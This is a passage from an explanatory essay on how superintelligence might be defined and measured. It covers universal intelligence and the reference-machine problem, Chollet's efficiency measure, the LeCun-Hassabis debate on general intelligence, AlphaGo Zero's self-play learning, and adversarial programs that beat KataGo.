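This seriously undermines the score. An AIXI that uses one reference machine can score close to the minimum on a measure that uses another. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also describes a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from acting at all.

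Legg and Hutter had listed objectivity among the advantages of their definition. They acknowledged that a different reference machine could change how agents rank, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. The 2015 result does not refute this expectation, because Leike and Hutter describe their own reference machines as unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory account of what a natural reference machine would be. One attempt ranked machines by how easily they simulate each other, and it failed because the mathematics has no stable solution.

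Another idea is to require short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and some ordinary one. But the dogmatic machine does well in one direction. If its AIXI abandons the rule only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward from following it, then by Leike and Hutter's formula the machine needs only about ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. Someone would also have to choose the ordinary machine, which brings back the original problem.

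Researchers could agree on a reference machine, as they have agreed on the length of a metre. But changing the machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent, whereas changing the unit of length never changes which of two tables is longer.

Better exploration does not solve this problem either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI's failures become less severe with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how strongly it believes each one, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Such an agent would sometimes test the dogma and escape it, but the weights in the score would still depend on which machine someone had chosen.

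### Where people would fall

Despite this weakness, the measure puts every agent on one scale, from random action to AIXI, which the human-based definitions cannot do. People are one point on that scale, and nothing in the mathematics makes that point a barrier. The scale also has a definite top, so the question of how intelligent anything can be has a formal answer once someone has fixed the reference machine.

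The neuroscientist Erik Hoel accepts that superintelligence can be defined this way, but he thinks the definition shows how odd the idea is. In an essay on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, first published in 2017, he argues that every human, even Einstein, would score low because most possible problems are alien to us and we are very bad at them. His example is picking out the two pixels of the same colour on a television screen.

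The formula gives problems different weights, so the number of alien problems alone doesn't determine how well people would score. Most of the score comes from the simplest environments, and Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple ones. Hoel's example is stronger than his general argument, though, because a short program could fill a screen with random colours and reward whoever found the matching pair, so the task might have a substantial weight in the score. Legg and Hutter also suggested that people might not score especially high compared with some machine learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, but they said experiments were needed to find out.

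If people do score low, a machine could outscore them on this scale without being an ASI. It might be excellent at matching pixels and finding patterns in strings of digits but unable to run a hospital. A score slightly above the human one would not rule this out, though a high enough score would on any sensible reference machine.

Hoel goes further and argues that superintelligence is impossible. He sees intelligence as adaptation to a small part of the space of all problems. Generalising from the No Free Lunch theorem, he argues that getting better at one part means getting worse at another. He compares a superintelligence to an organism fitter than every existing species in that species' own habitat. It would have to reproduce faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He argues that nobody could make such an organism, even though it is easy to define. In a later note he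 concedes that single AI systems now do well at many tasks, and he expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, but he still thinks superintelligence is impossible.

The analogy sets too high a standard for an ASI, which only has to be far better than people at nearly everything people do. Even AIXI is not the best agent in every environment. A reader replying to the essay points out that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, whatever the theorems about trade-offs imply. There may be a point at which every gain on some problems requires a loss on others, but like other limits on intelligence, it need not be near the human level.

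### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objects to treating skill as intelligence. He argues that developers can give a program any level of skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person's skill at it is evidence of a general ability to learn, whereas a chess program's skill may only be evidence of its programmers' intelligence.

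Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a stated scope of tasks. The calculation accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how different the new tasks were from those it had already met. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten hours of play and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent.

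The contrast with universal intelligence is narrower than it looks. Fast learners also score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure, since slow learners miss out on rewards, but nothing is deducted for built-in knowledge. Agent A in the toy example would get the same 0.9 in environment 1 whether it learned the environment quickly or its designer programmed in the answer. Legg and Hutter intended this, because they care about how well an agent performs. They would accept even an absurdly large table of answers if it worked.

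Chollet's approach is also narrower in scope. He considers tasks within human experience and says that "generality" in his sense is relative to people. He does not think it is reasonable to aim for competence at every task that anything in the universe could practically tackle. ARC, the puzzle test he proposed in the same paper and the forerunner of ARC-AGI-3, relies only on knowledge close to what people have from birth. This makes comparisons with people fairer, but it brings back the human yardstick that Legg and Hutter wanted to remove.

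*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the ordinary idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. That seems fair. A machine that needed a million times more data than a person, but ended up better than whole research fields at virtually everything, would be an ASI by DeepMind's definition, though Chollet's measure might rank it below a child. His definition is a better guide to how a system will cope with something new than to how much it can already do.

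### How DeepMind uses the measure

Legg and Hutter both co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, DeepMind's 2026 report, which uses their measure more modestly than the 2007 paper might suggest. Genewein and colleagues say that their use of it is "not literal", and they do not calculate a score for any system. They use the measure to describe a continuum from AGI to ASI, to define a theoretical end point, and to think about what happens as the range of tasks gets wider.

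They also concede that it does not apply neatly to today's models. AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no data, whereas a large language model has finished most of its learning before anyone uses it. They say that AIXI should instead be compared with the model's architecture and training method, judged by total success over a lifetime of learning. A comparison with a trained model would require giving AIXI the same training data first. Even then, the more specialised system might do better on a particular set of tests, and AIXI is certain to have the advantage only if the set is broad enough.

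In response to the complaint that "all computable tasks" is too broad, Genewein and colleagues suggest that the measure could be limited to tasks of current and future human interest. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI, so a less drastic option is to keep every task but give more weight to the ones people care about. They note that changing the reference machine is one way to shift the weights. The choice of reference machine, which undermines the measure's objectivity, therefore also lets people adapt the measure to their own world. But someone then has to decide which tasks matter to people, so the result depends on a human point of view.

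The theory is of limited help in judging whether anyone can build an ASI. Genewein and colleagues see some support for current methods, because training a large network to predict text bears a rough and limited resemblance to the prediction that AIXI does perfectly. They call such arguments neither complete nor conclusive. Some algorithms provably get closer to AIXI as they get more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for each equal step up the scale. A maximum score far above the human one therefore wouldn't show that anyone could get enough computing power to come near it.

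## LeCun and Hassabis on whether human intelligence is general

In December 2025 the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether people have general intelligence at all. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was leaving Meta to start his own company. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind. Both expect machines to equal people eventually, but they disagree about whether a human being is a general-purpose learner or a specialised animal.

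### The exchange

LeCun began the argument on 15 December in a podcast interview, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025). He said that the concept of general intelligence "makes absolutely no sense", because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. He called people's belief that they are general an illusion. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to explore a large tree of possible moves.

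Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which in Legg and Hutter's sense covers all computable environments. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes much of the post. Hassabis accepted that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he counted an architecture as general if in theory it could learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)", and he thought human brains and large AI models both come close to this. On chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

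LeCun answered that the dispute was largely about vocabulary, and that what matters is how efficiently a system works with limited resources. He takes a similar position in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. There he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains, and objects only to the word "general". He prefers the term "artificial super intelligence" to AGI because it involves no assumption about the nature of human intelligence. It is therefore a misreading to cite LeCun's view that human intelligence is specialised as a reason to think ASI impossible.

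### Evolution, Moravec's paradox and Magnus Carlsen

LeCun set out his case more fully in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, written with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They argue that evolution tuned people to the skills needed for survival in the physical world, and that human intelligence feels general to people only because they cannot perceive their blind spots.

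Part of their evidence is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Computers struggle with tasks that people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, but do much better at tasks that people find hard, such as chess. The usual explanation is that evolution refined movement and vision over hundreds of millions of years but did not select for skill at chess. LeCun mentions that science fiction writers once imagined testing a robot's intelligence by asking it to solve an integral, which ordinary software can now do. He was still using the paradox in January 2026, remarking that AI could pass the bar exam but there were no domestic robots (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

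The paradox is good evidence that how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how hard it is to compute. It also suggests that human abilities are as uneven as a machine's, and that they seem uniform only because people use themselves as the standard.

The other main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. LeCun and his co-authors say he is good at chess only for a human, not objectively, because it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. This is useful evidence that ability isn't capped at the human level, at least in chess. But it doesn't show that people lack general ability, which is different from being the best at any one thing, just as a decathlete is a better all-round athlete than the specialist sprinters who run faster.

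Hassabis's point about inventing chess is harder to reconcile with the paper's claim that people adapt superbly within the range of tasks they evolved to address, and poorly outside it. Our ancestors did not need algebra or aircraft design to survive, yet people learned both. If these skills fall within the range because they reuse older ones, such as planning and spatial reasoning, then the range includes nearly everything people have ever learned to do, and calling people specialised means much less. LeCun's side can partly answer that the 747 took thousands of engineers and written knowledge built up over centuries, so some of the credit belongs to culture and tools rather than the individual brain.

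### Counting yes/no functions

LeCun also made a mathematical argument in an earlier interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each carries one bit, recognising a pattern means computing a yes/no function of a million binary inputs. He said the visual cortex could compute only a tiny sliver of all such functions.

Two binary inputs, for example, have four possible combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11). A yes/no function gives an answer for each combination, so writing out the function takes four bits. Since each of the four answers can be yes or no, there are 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, such functions. Each additional input doubles the number of combinations, so 60 inputs have 2<sup>60</sup>, and writing out an arbitrary function of them takes about 1.15 × 10<sup>18</sup> bits.

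Nobody knows exactly how much a brain can store. If it has 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons, and each holds ten bits, it can store 10<sup>16</sup> bits, less than a hundredth of the number needed for the function. Even if this guess is a thousand times too low, the argument still works with 70 inputs instead of 60.

Storing the functions more cleverly would rarely help. Some functions follow a short rule, such as "yes if an even number of the inputs are 1", and a person can apply that rule to any number of inputs. But there are far fewer short descriptions than functions, so any scheme would save more than 30 bits on fewer than one function in a billion. LeCun makes the same point in *Learning Abstractions*, saying that almost everything is random by any measure of complexity. A related problem is that a function of more than a few inputs may need exponentially many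 parameters, which a speaker on a panel at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) called the curse of dimensionality.

So the brain cannot represent most possible functions, but neither can anything else. The table applies the same arithmetic to other memories.

| Memory | Size in bits | Most inputs for which it could store any yes/no function |
|---|---|---|
| One-terabyte drive | 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 42 |
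| Brain, on the guess above | 10<sup>16</sup> | 53 |
| One-exabyte data centre | 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 62 |
| One bit for each of roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe | 10<sup>80</sup> | 265 |

The data centre has a million times the drive's memory but can handle only 20 more inputs. For the million inputs in LeCun's optic nerve example, the number of bits needed has more than 301,000 digits. Any superintelligence anyone could build would also handle only a tiny fraction of the possible functions, so the counting argument does not distinguish people from computers. It shows that "general" must mean something less than "able to learn any function", and Hassabis had already conceded that finite systems must specialise.

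Almost all of the functions in this count are also arbitrary lists of answers with no pattern, and hardly anyone would want to learn one. Knowing what share of the functions with a usable pattern people can learn would be much more informative, but counting bits doesn't measure that.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

LeCun and his co-authors also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for optimisation in 1997. It shows that no method does better than any other when performance is averaged equally over all possible problems. A similar result holds for learning.

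The 16 functions of two inputs show why. Suppose a learner sees the answers for three of the four input combinations, all of them yes, and has to guess the fourth. Exactly two of the 16 functions fit those answers, one where the fourth is yes and one where it is no. A learner that continues the pattern is right about the first function, and a learner that always bets against the pattern is right about the second. The same is true for any other three answers, so over all 16 functions both learners are right half the time, the same as guessing by coin toss.

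LeCun concludes in *Learning Abstractions* that any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. That is a fair claim about all possible functions. If someone picks a function at random, a learner's guesses about cases it has not seen are no better than coin tosses, whatever its method. Its chance of getting at least 600 of 1,000 unseen cases right is less than one in a billion.

But averaging over all functions equally is a very strong assumption. In the real world, neighbouring points in a picture usually belong to the same object, and a law of physics that held yesterday holds today. A learner that expects such regularities will do well on a great many real problems, though badly on countless functions that have no pattern. LeCun's own research depends on such regularities. He hopes to train a generic model on data from many sources and then adapt it to a particular experiment,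 which would be pointless if the sources had nothing in common.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization* uses the theorem first to argue that truly general AI is not feasible. The paper reasons that a system with finite energy has to divide it among infinitely many tasks, so each one gets almost nothing. This argument is separate from the theorem, which would hold even if energy were unlimited. The energy argument also assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others, but a student who learns to read makes progress in law, medicine and history at once. The paper concedes that training on several tasks can improve performance when they share an underlying structure, but adds that unrelated tasks can compete for a model's capacity and make it worse at each.

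The paper also uses the theorem to argue that specialists will beat generalists. Its slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. AlphaFold, which was designed only for proteins, is good evidence that a narrow focus can succeed. However, the authors allow that a broad system might match the specialist if it developed specialised parts internally, and some current models already send each query to a different subset of their parameters. A broad system could also run AlphaFold as a tool.

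Even if specialist machines usually outperform general ones, that doesn't rule out an ASI, which has to outperform people, not every specialist machine. The No Free Lunch theorem doesn't rule one out either, because it averages over all possible problems equally, and the tasks people do are nothing like an equal sample of those.

### What a Turing machine can do with enough time

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program that any computer can run. Hassabis argued that brains are approximate Turing machines and are therefore general. The argument has some merit, because a patient person with a pencil and an endless supply of paper could follow any program step by step, and so could in principle do any computable task.

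The argument is too broad, though, because an old pocket-sized computer would pass the same test if someone kept adding memory. If passing that test makes an intelligence general, then generality has little to do with being clever.

Running a program is also different from learning one. A laptop with enough memory could run the best chess program in the world, but it would not have found that program by itself. In principle, a machine that could recognise success could try every possible program until one worked, but the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length. The phrase "given enough time" therefore includes searches that would never finish in practice.

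Even following a known program by hand takes too long to be practical. The V100 chip in Carlsmith's estimates performs about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. A person who took ten seconds over each operation would need about 32 million years to do one second of the chip's work.

LeCun's historical example of the same problem is the General Problem Solver, a program Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s on the idea that a machine can solve any problem by searching for an answer that passes a check. They had not realised how quickly such searches grow. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A computer that checked a billion routes a second would need about two years for 20 cities and nearly ten million years for 25. Better methods are far faster on most real maps because they exploit regularities, so the practical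 question is again about structure, which Turing's result does not cover.

If brains and computers can in principle carry out the same computations, as Hassabis argues, then machines can in principle do any task that a human brain does by computation. But the argument assumes that the brain works by computation, and it doesn't show what resources a machine would need.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

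LeCun and his co-authors want AI researchers to stop aiming for AGI, and they propose three tests for any replacement. The goal must be feasible, it must be internally consistent, and people must be able to assess progress towards it. They find that the well-known definitions all fail at least one test:

- Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible, they say, because no finite system could do well in so many environments.
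- Hassabis's "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" is inconsistent, because it calls human abilities general.
- OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" is impossible to assess, because the list of tasks keeps growing.

The criticism of Legg and Hutter treats their scale as a target, but a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top of it. The objection about consistency is mostly about the word "general". A hospital can be called general without contradiction even though it doesn't treat every illness of every species. The third objection is the most serious, and it also applies to most definitions of ASI.

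Their replacement is **Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI)**, which can adapt to exceed humans "at any task humans can do" and can adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. The definition is close to Chollet's, but they reject his view that researchers should measure progress specifically against human intelligence.

SAI requires only the capacity to become superhuman, while ASI, as researchers usually define it, must already perform at that level. A system that had not yet learned any medicine could qualify as SAI if it could learn enough to outdo the best doctors. The difference might be small in practice if the system learned quickly, but a system that needed ten years to learn each profession would be hard to call superintelligent.

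It isn't clear that SAI meets the paper's own criteria. A system that can learn to beat people at everything they do is at least as broad as the AGI that Hassabis describes, so if breadth makes AGI infeasible, it makes SAI infeasible too. Comparing learning speeds still requires choosing which tasks to include. The paper also leaves "utility" undefined, so nobody can yet say which tasks outside the human domain count. The abstract requires only "anything important that we can do", while the formal definition covers any human task, and the paper itself uses this distinction to sort other definitions.

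### What is verbal and what evidence could settle

Most of the disagreement in the December exchange is about the meaning of the word "general". Both men accept that people can learn a very wide range of useful things, that machines beat people at chess, and that no finite system can master every possible function. In the earlier interview, LeCun agreed that people are general with respect to everything they can imagine, but added that what they can imagine is a tiny part of what is possible. Hassabis could accept that without changing his position much.

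The word "general" still causes confusion, partly because Hassabis has used it inconsistently. In December he explained generality by what a Turing machine could learn, but a month later at Davos, as Kahn reports, he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. A home computer with extra memory meets the first standard but falls far short of the second. In the Davos talks he also said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, while Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes four academics in San Diego who argued in *Nature* that it had already arrived. Hassabis and these academics may still agree about what any particular system can do.

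Experiments could settle other parts of the dispute. LeCun predicts that a person whose eyes received a scrambled picture, with every pixel moved to a fixed but random place, would never learn to see normally, because the neurons that would have to work together are too far apart in the visual cortex and are not connected. A simple neural network in which every pixel connects to every unit of the first layer would learn scrambled pictures as well as ordinary ones, because its design ignores which pixels are neighbours. If people failed completely where such a network succeeded, that would be direct evidence that the human design is specialised. But a person might slowly work out the scrambling with pencil and paper, by noting which pixels tend to change together. That would support Hassabis's view that people can learn such things in principle, as well as LeCun's view that they would learn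 them inefficiently.

Researchers can also measure how much learning one skill helps with another. They could train one model on 50 tasks with a fixed amount of computation, divide the same amount among 50 specialist models, and compare the results. If the single model did better on most tasks, the proteins-and-laundry argument would look weak, at least for that set. If the specialists outperformed it by a wide margin, and the margin grew with the number of tasks, LeCun's case against a single general system would be much stronger.

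The two men also differ about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. At Davos LeCun said that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, because such models cannot predict the consequences of their actions in the physical world. Hassabis thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. The gaps he named were learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. By May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun was suggesting that current language models are not intelligent at all, because real intelligence means solving new problems without prior training. ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games, comes close to testing that ability.

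LeCun doubts language models partly because of how their errors accumulate. If a model has a chance *e* of going wrong at each word, and one mistake ruins the answer, its chance of getting *n* words right is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of 1%, that is 37% for 100 words and about one in 23,000 for 1,000 words. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. Under those assumptions, the AI translation of a 500,000-line program that Genewein and colleagues mention would have been practically impossible. LeCun could answer that a system that tests its code and tries again is no longer a pure language model, since he already says this of models that generate many candidate answers and pick the best. His prediction about pure language models might then be correct, but it would not show how far the systems that companies actually build can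 go.

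## AlphaGo Zero and superhuman play learned without human examples

Board games offer a direct test of whether a machine needs human examples to surpass people. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, began by learning to imitate expert moves. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and trained on no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains how it learned.

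### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, which receives the current position and the last few moves and produces two outputs. The first is a probability for each of the 362 possible moves (361 points plus passing), used as a first guess at what to play. The second is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates how likely the current player is to win.

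Before each move, the program explores possible sequences of moves and replies, a procedure called tree search. It runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move that led there.

At each step of a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the move's average result so far, and the other is a bonus for moves that look promising but that the search has rarely tried:

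bonus = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

P is the probability the network assigns to the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant that controls how widely the search explores.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has a probability of 0.6, and the search has tried it 80 times for an average result of 0.1. Move B has a probability of 0.1, and the search has tried it only 4 times, for an average of 0.3. A's bonus is about 0.07 and its total 0.17, while B's bonus is 0.2 and its total 0.5. The next simulation therefore tries B, even though the network gave A a higher probability. If B keeps doing well, it will end up with the most visits, and the program will usually play it.

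The program then learns from games against itself. Training moves the network's move probabilities closer to each move's share of the visits, and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result. If B received 75% of the visits, training raises its probability from 10% towards 75%. The next search starts from better guesses, so it finds better moves, which become the next training targets. The rules of Go determine who won each game, so if the network overrates a losing position, training on the results tends to lower its estimate.

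### The results

After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. It used four of Google's specialised AI chips, while its opponent used 48. A larger version then trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. The table gives each program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength on which a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning.

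| Program | Used human games? | Notable result | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Beat the European champion Fan Hui, 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, to begin with | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | None | 3,055 |

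The match against Master is the most informative, because Master used the same learning method and type of network but started from human games and some hand-designed features. The last row shows that without search, the network is slightly weaker than the program that beat Fan Hui.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players, using amateur games. It predicted 54.3% of the moves in a separate set of professional games, while the self-taught network predicted 49.0% after three days of training. The self-taught program was nevertheless beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training, so predicting experts' moves is a different skill from playing well. Because the human-trained network never practised against itself, the comparison doesn't show that starting with human games is a bad approach.

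AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people know about Go. It found several corner sequences that professionals use, and later tended to play variations that nobody had known instead. But it didn't learn until late in its training how to handle "ladders", long zigzag captures that human beginners learn early.

AlphaZero, a related program that taught itself chess, shows a similar overlap. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from activity inside its network, although it had never seen a human game. Some human concepts evidently reflect the structure of chess more than the peculiarities of the human brain.

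### Why Go is a favourable case

The experiment shows that human examples were unnecessary in one domain with exact rules and a clear score. As in chess, the program surpassed human play. People still supplied a good deal of knowledge. Silver and colleagues list the rules, the scoring system, the grid and the fact that rotating the board changes nothing important. The rules matter most, because they let the program simulate any sequence of moves perfectly with very little computation.

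Few real problems allow attempts as fast and as easy to score as games of Go. A chemist who needed 4.9 million experiments and ran one a day would take more than 13,000 years. A thousand laboratories working at that rate could finish in about 13 years, but they would need a reliable way to score each result. Self-play also provides an opponent as strong as the learner, so the task gets harder as the learner improves, and the search for a cancer drug has no equivalent. Silver and colleagues describe the method as most directly applicable to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see the whole position.

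The program also needed far more practice than human players do. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, so the three-day run used roughly 27 lifetimes of practice. That is a poor performance by Chollet's measure, but it matters little in tasks where a program can easily get that much practice.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People might be unable to understand skills that machines develop without being taught. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

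The researchers looked for concepts as directions in the network's internal activity. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior lines it had considered, and calculated a direction that consistently separated the two. They then kept only concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They discarded 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not represent them better than human games did.

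Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, tried to solve puzzles that illustrated these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Three of them improved from 0 to 5, 4 to 7 and 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together, they went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

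In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it directly. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the defence around Black's king, because the pawn has moved. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and still have the better position.

The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. All four players were taught, so there was no untaught group to show how much they would have improved anyway. Studying the solutions may simply have prompted them to look for stranger moves. But the scores may also understate what they learned. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that in the final round players often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another.

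The results suggest that people, or at least the best players in the world, can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge. They don't show how much, because the method selected concepts that a weaker program could learn.

### A superhuman program that loses to bad players

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, specifically to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Each adversary learned in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero but played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. The training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

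When KataGo played without search, the first adversary tricked it into passing too early and losing on points. After the researchers blocked that trick, a second adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and leaving it in danger until the adversary captured all of it. The second adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move.

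Both adversaries could beat KataGo, which could beat any professional, but they played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. Human experts also learned to carry out the ring strategy without a computer's help and consistently beat several superhuman programs with it.

KataGo's developer tried to remove the weakness by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. The developer added more examples, but another adversary still won 56% against the May 2024 version, which ran 65,536 simulations per move. These win rates are well below the original ones, so the defence helped, but the adversaries won with positions that people find easy to handle.

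A human champion would look worse if someone could freeze the champion's mind and play millions of games against it in search of a flaw. A real champion who lost to a strange trick would think about it before the next game. Even so, KataGo kept losing after its developer had trained it on the trick. Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform people *reliably*, and the KataGo results show that an enormous average advantage doesn't guarantee that.

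### Is there a single scale of intelligence?

KataGo's weakness would not surprise Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", with uneven abilities and errors that few people would make (*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, 2026). Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in environments, but they argue that any way of listing the possible goals and environments, weighting them and adding up the scores would be arbitrary. They therefore want to stop describing AI progress as a sequence from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence.

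KataGo fits this description closely. It also supports their advice that one bizarre failure in a test doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. KataGo still plays Go well despite such a failure. The chess results fit the description less well, because AlphaZero's network contained many human concepts and grandmasters apparently learned some of its new ones. Strangeness is a matter of degree, as the paper accepts, and study can reduce it.

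The best reply builds on Chalmers's idea of comparing particular capacities instead of general intelligence. Suppose a person scores 5 on each of three tasks and a machine scores 9, 8 and 7. The machine ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. If it scores 9, 9 and 3, the person ranks higher only if the third task counts for more than two-thirds of the total. A machine far better than people at nearly everything would therefore rank above them on almost any reasonable weighting, even though two more evenly matched systems might be impossible to rank.

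KataGo shows a problem with this reply, because a program can be superhuman at a task overall and still be weak at part of it. KataGo is superhuman at Go as a whole, but if Go is divided into ordinary positions and positions with large rings of stones, it is superhuman at the first and worse than an amateur at some of the second. Any list of tasks could conceal similar gaps. "Better at nearly everything" still has meaning, but testers have to search for weaknesses as well as average the scores.

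How much a single number leaves out is also partly an empirical question. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that it loses a great deal of information when different abilities are weakly correlated. Genewein and colleagues point to "benchmark stitching", a statistical method that combines many tests to compare AI models on a common scale. Such a scale is useful for comparing models if those that do better on one test usually do better on the others, but it would still miss any weakness that none of the tests covered.

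Their forecast is less convincing. They think people will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI has a different architecture from the brain. A different design is a good reason to expect different mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that people will be better at anything in particular. For example, a pocket calculator is nothing like a brain, and people can't beat it at any kind of long multiplication.

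### The Abstraction Barrier

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, large language models initially learn almost entirely from people. Genewein and colleagues list this among the possible obstacles to ASI, calling it the "Abstraction Barrier". Their co-author Alexander Lerchner formulated the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human writing may be unable to go beyond human concepts. Under this hypothesis, they could recombine those concepts faster than any person and with a better memory, but could not invent fundamentally new ones.

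The report supports this with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. On this view, test scores are rising rapidly because models are mastering what people already know, and progress could slow once they have.

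The thought experiment is less damaging than it looks, because no person could have got from Newton's predecessors to Einstein alone either. That took generations of scientists, along with telescopes, clocks and laboratories. A fair test would give the model instruments and let it run experiments for a long time. Genewein and colleagues partly concede the point when they describe concept discovery as the work of whole societies over millennia.

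Lerchner also makes a stronger claim, that computation cannot discover new basic concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols with physical reality. AlphaZero is some evidence against a broad version of this claim, since it formed concepts that human games did not seem to contain. Lerchner could answer that people had already turned chess into symbols and rules, whereas a physicist has to find the right symbols first. That difference is real, and the board-game results don't settle whether his claim holds for learning from the physical world.

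Even if the barrier exists, it might not prevent ASI. Genewein and colleagues suggest that it could keep each system near the human level while very large groups of them still became superhuman. Systems could also learn from sensors and experiments instead of text, though faster computers would not speed up the experiments.

### Can reinforcement learning take language models further?

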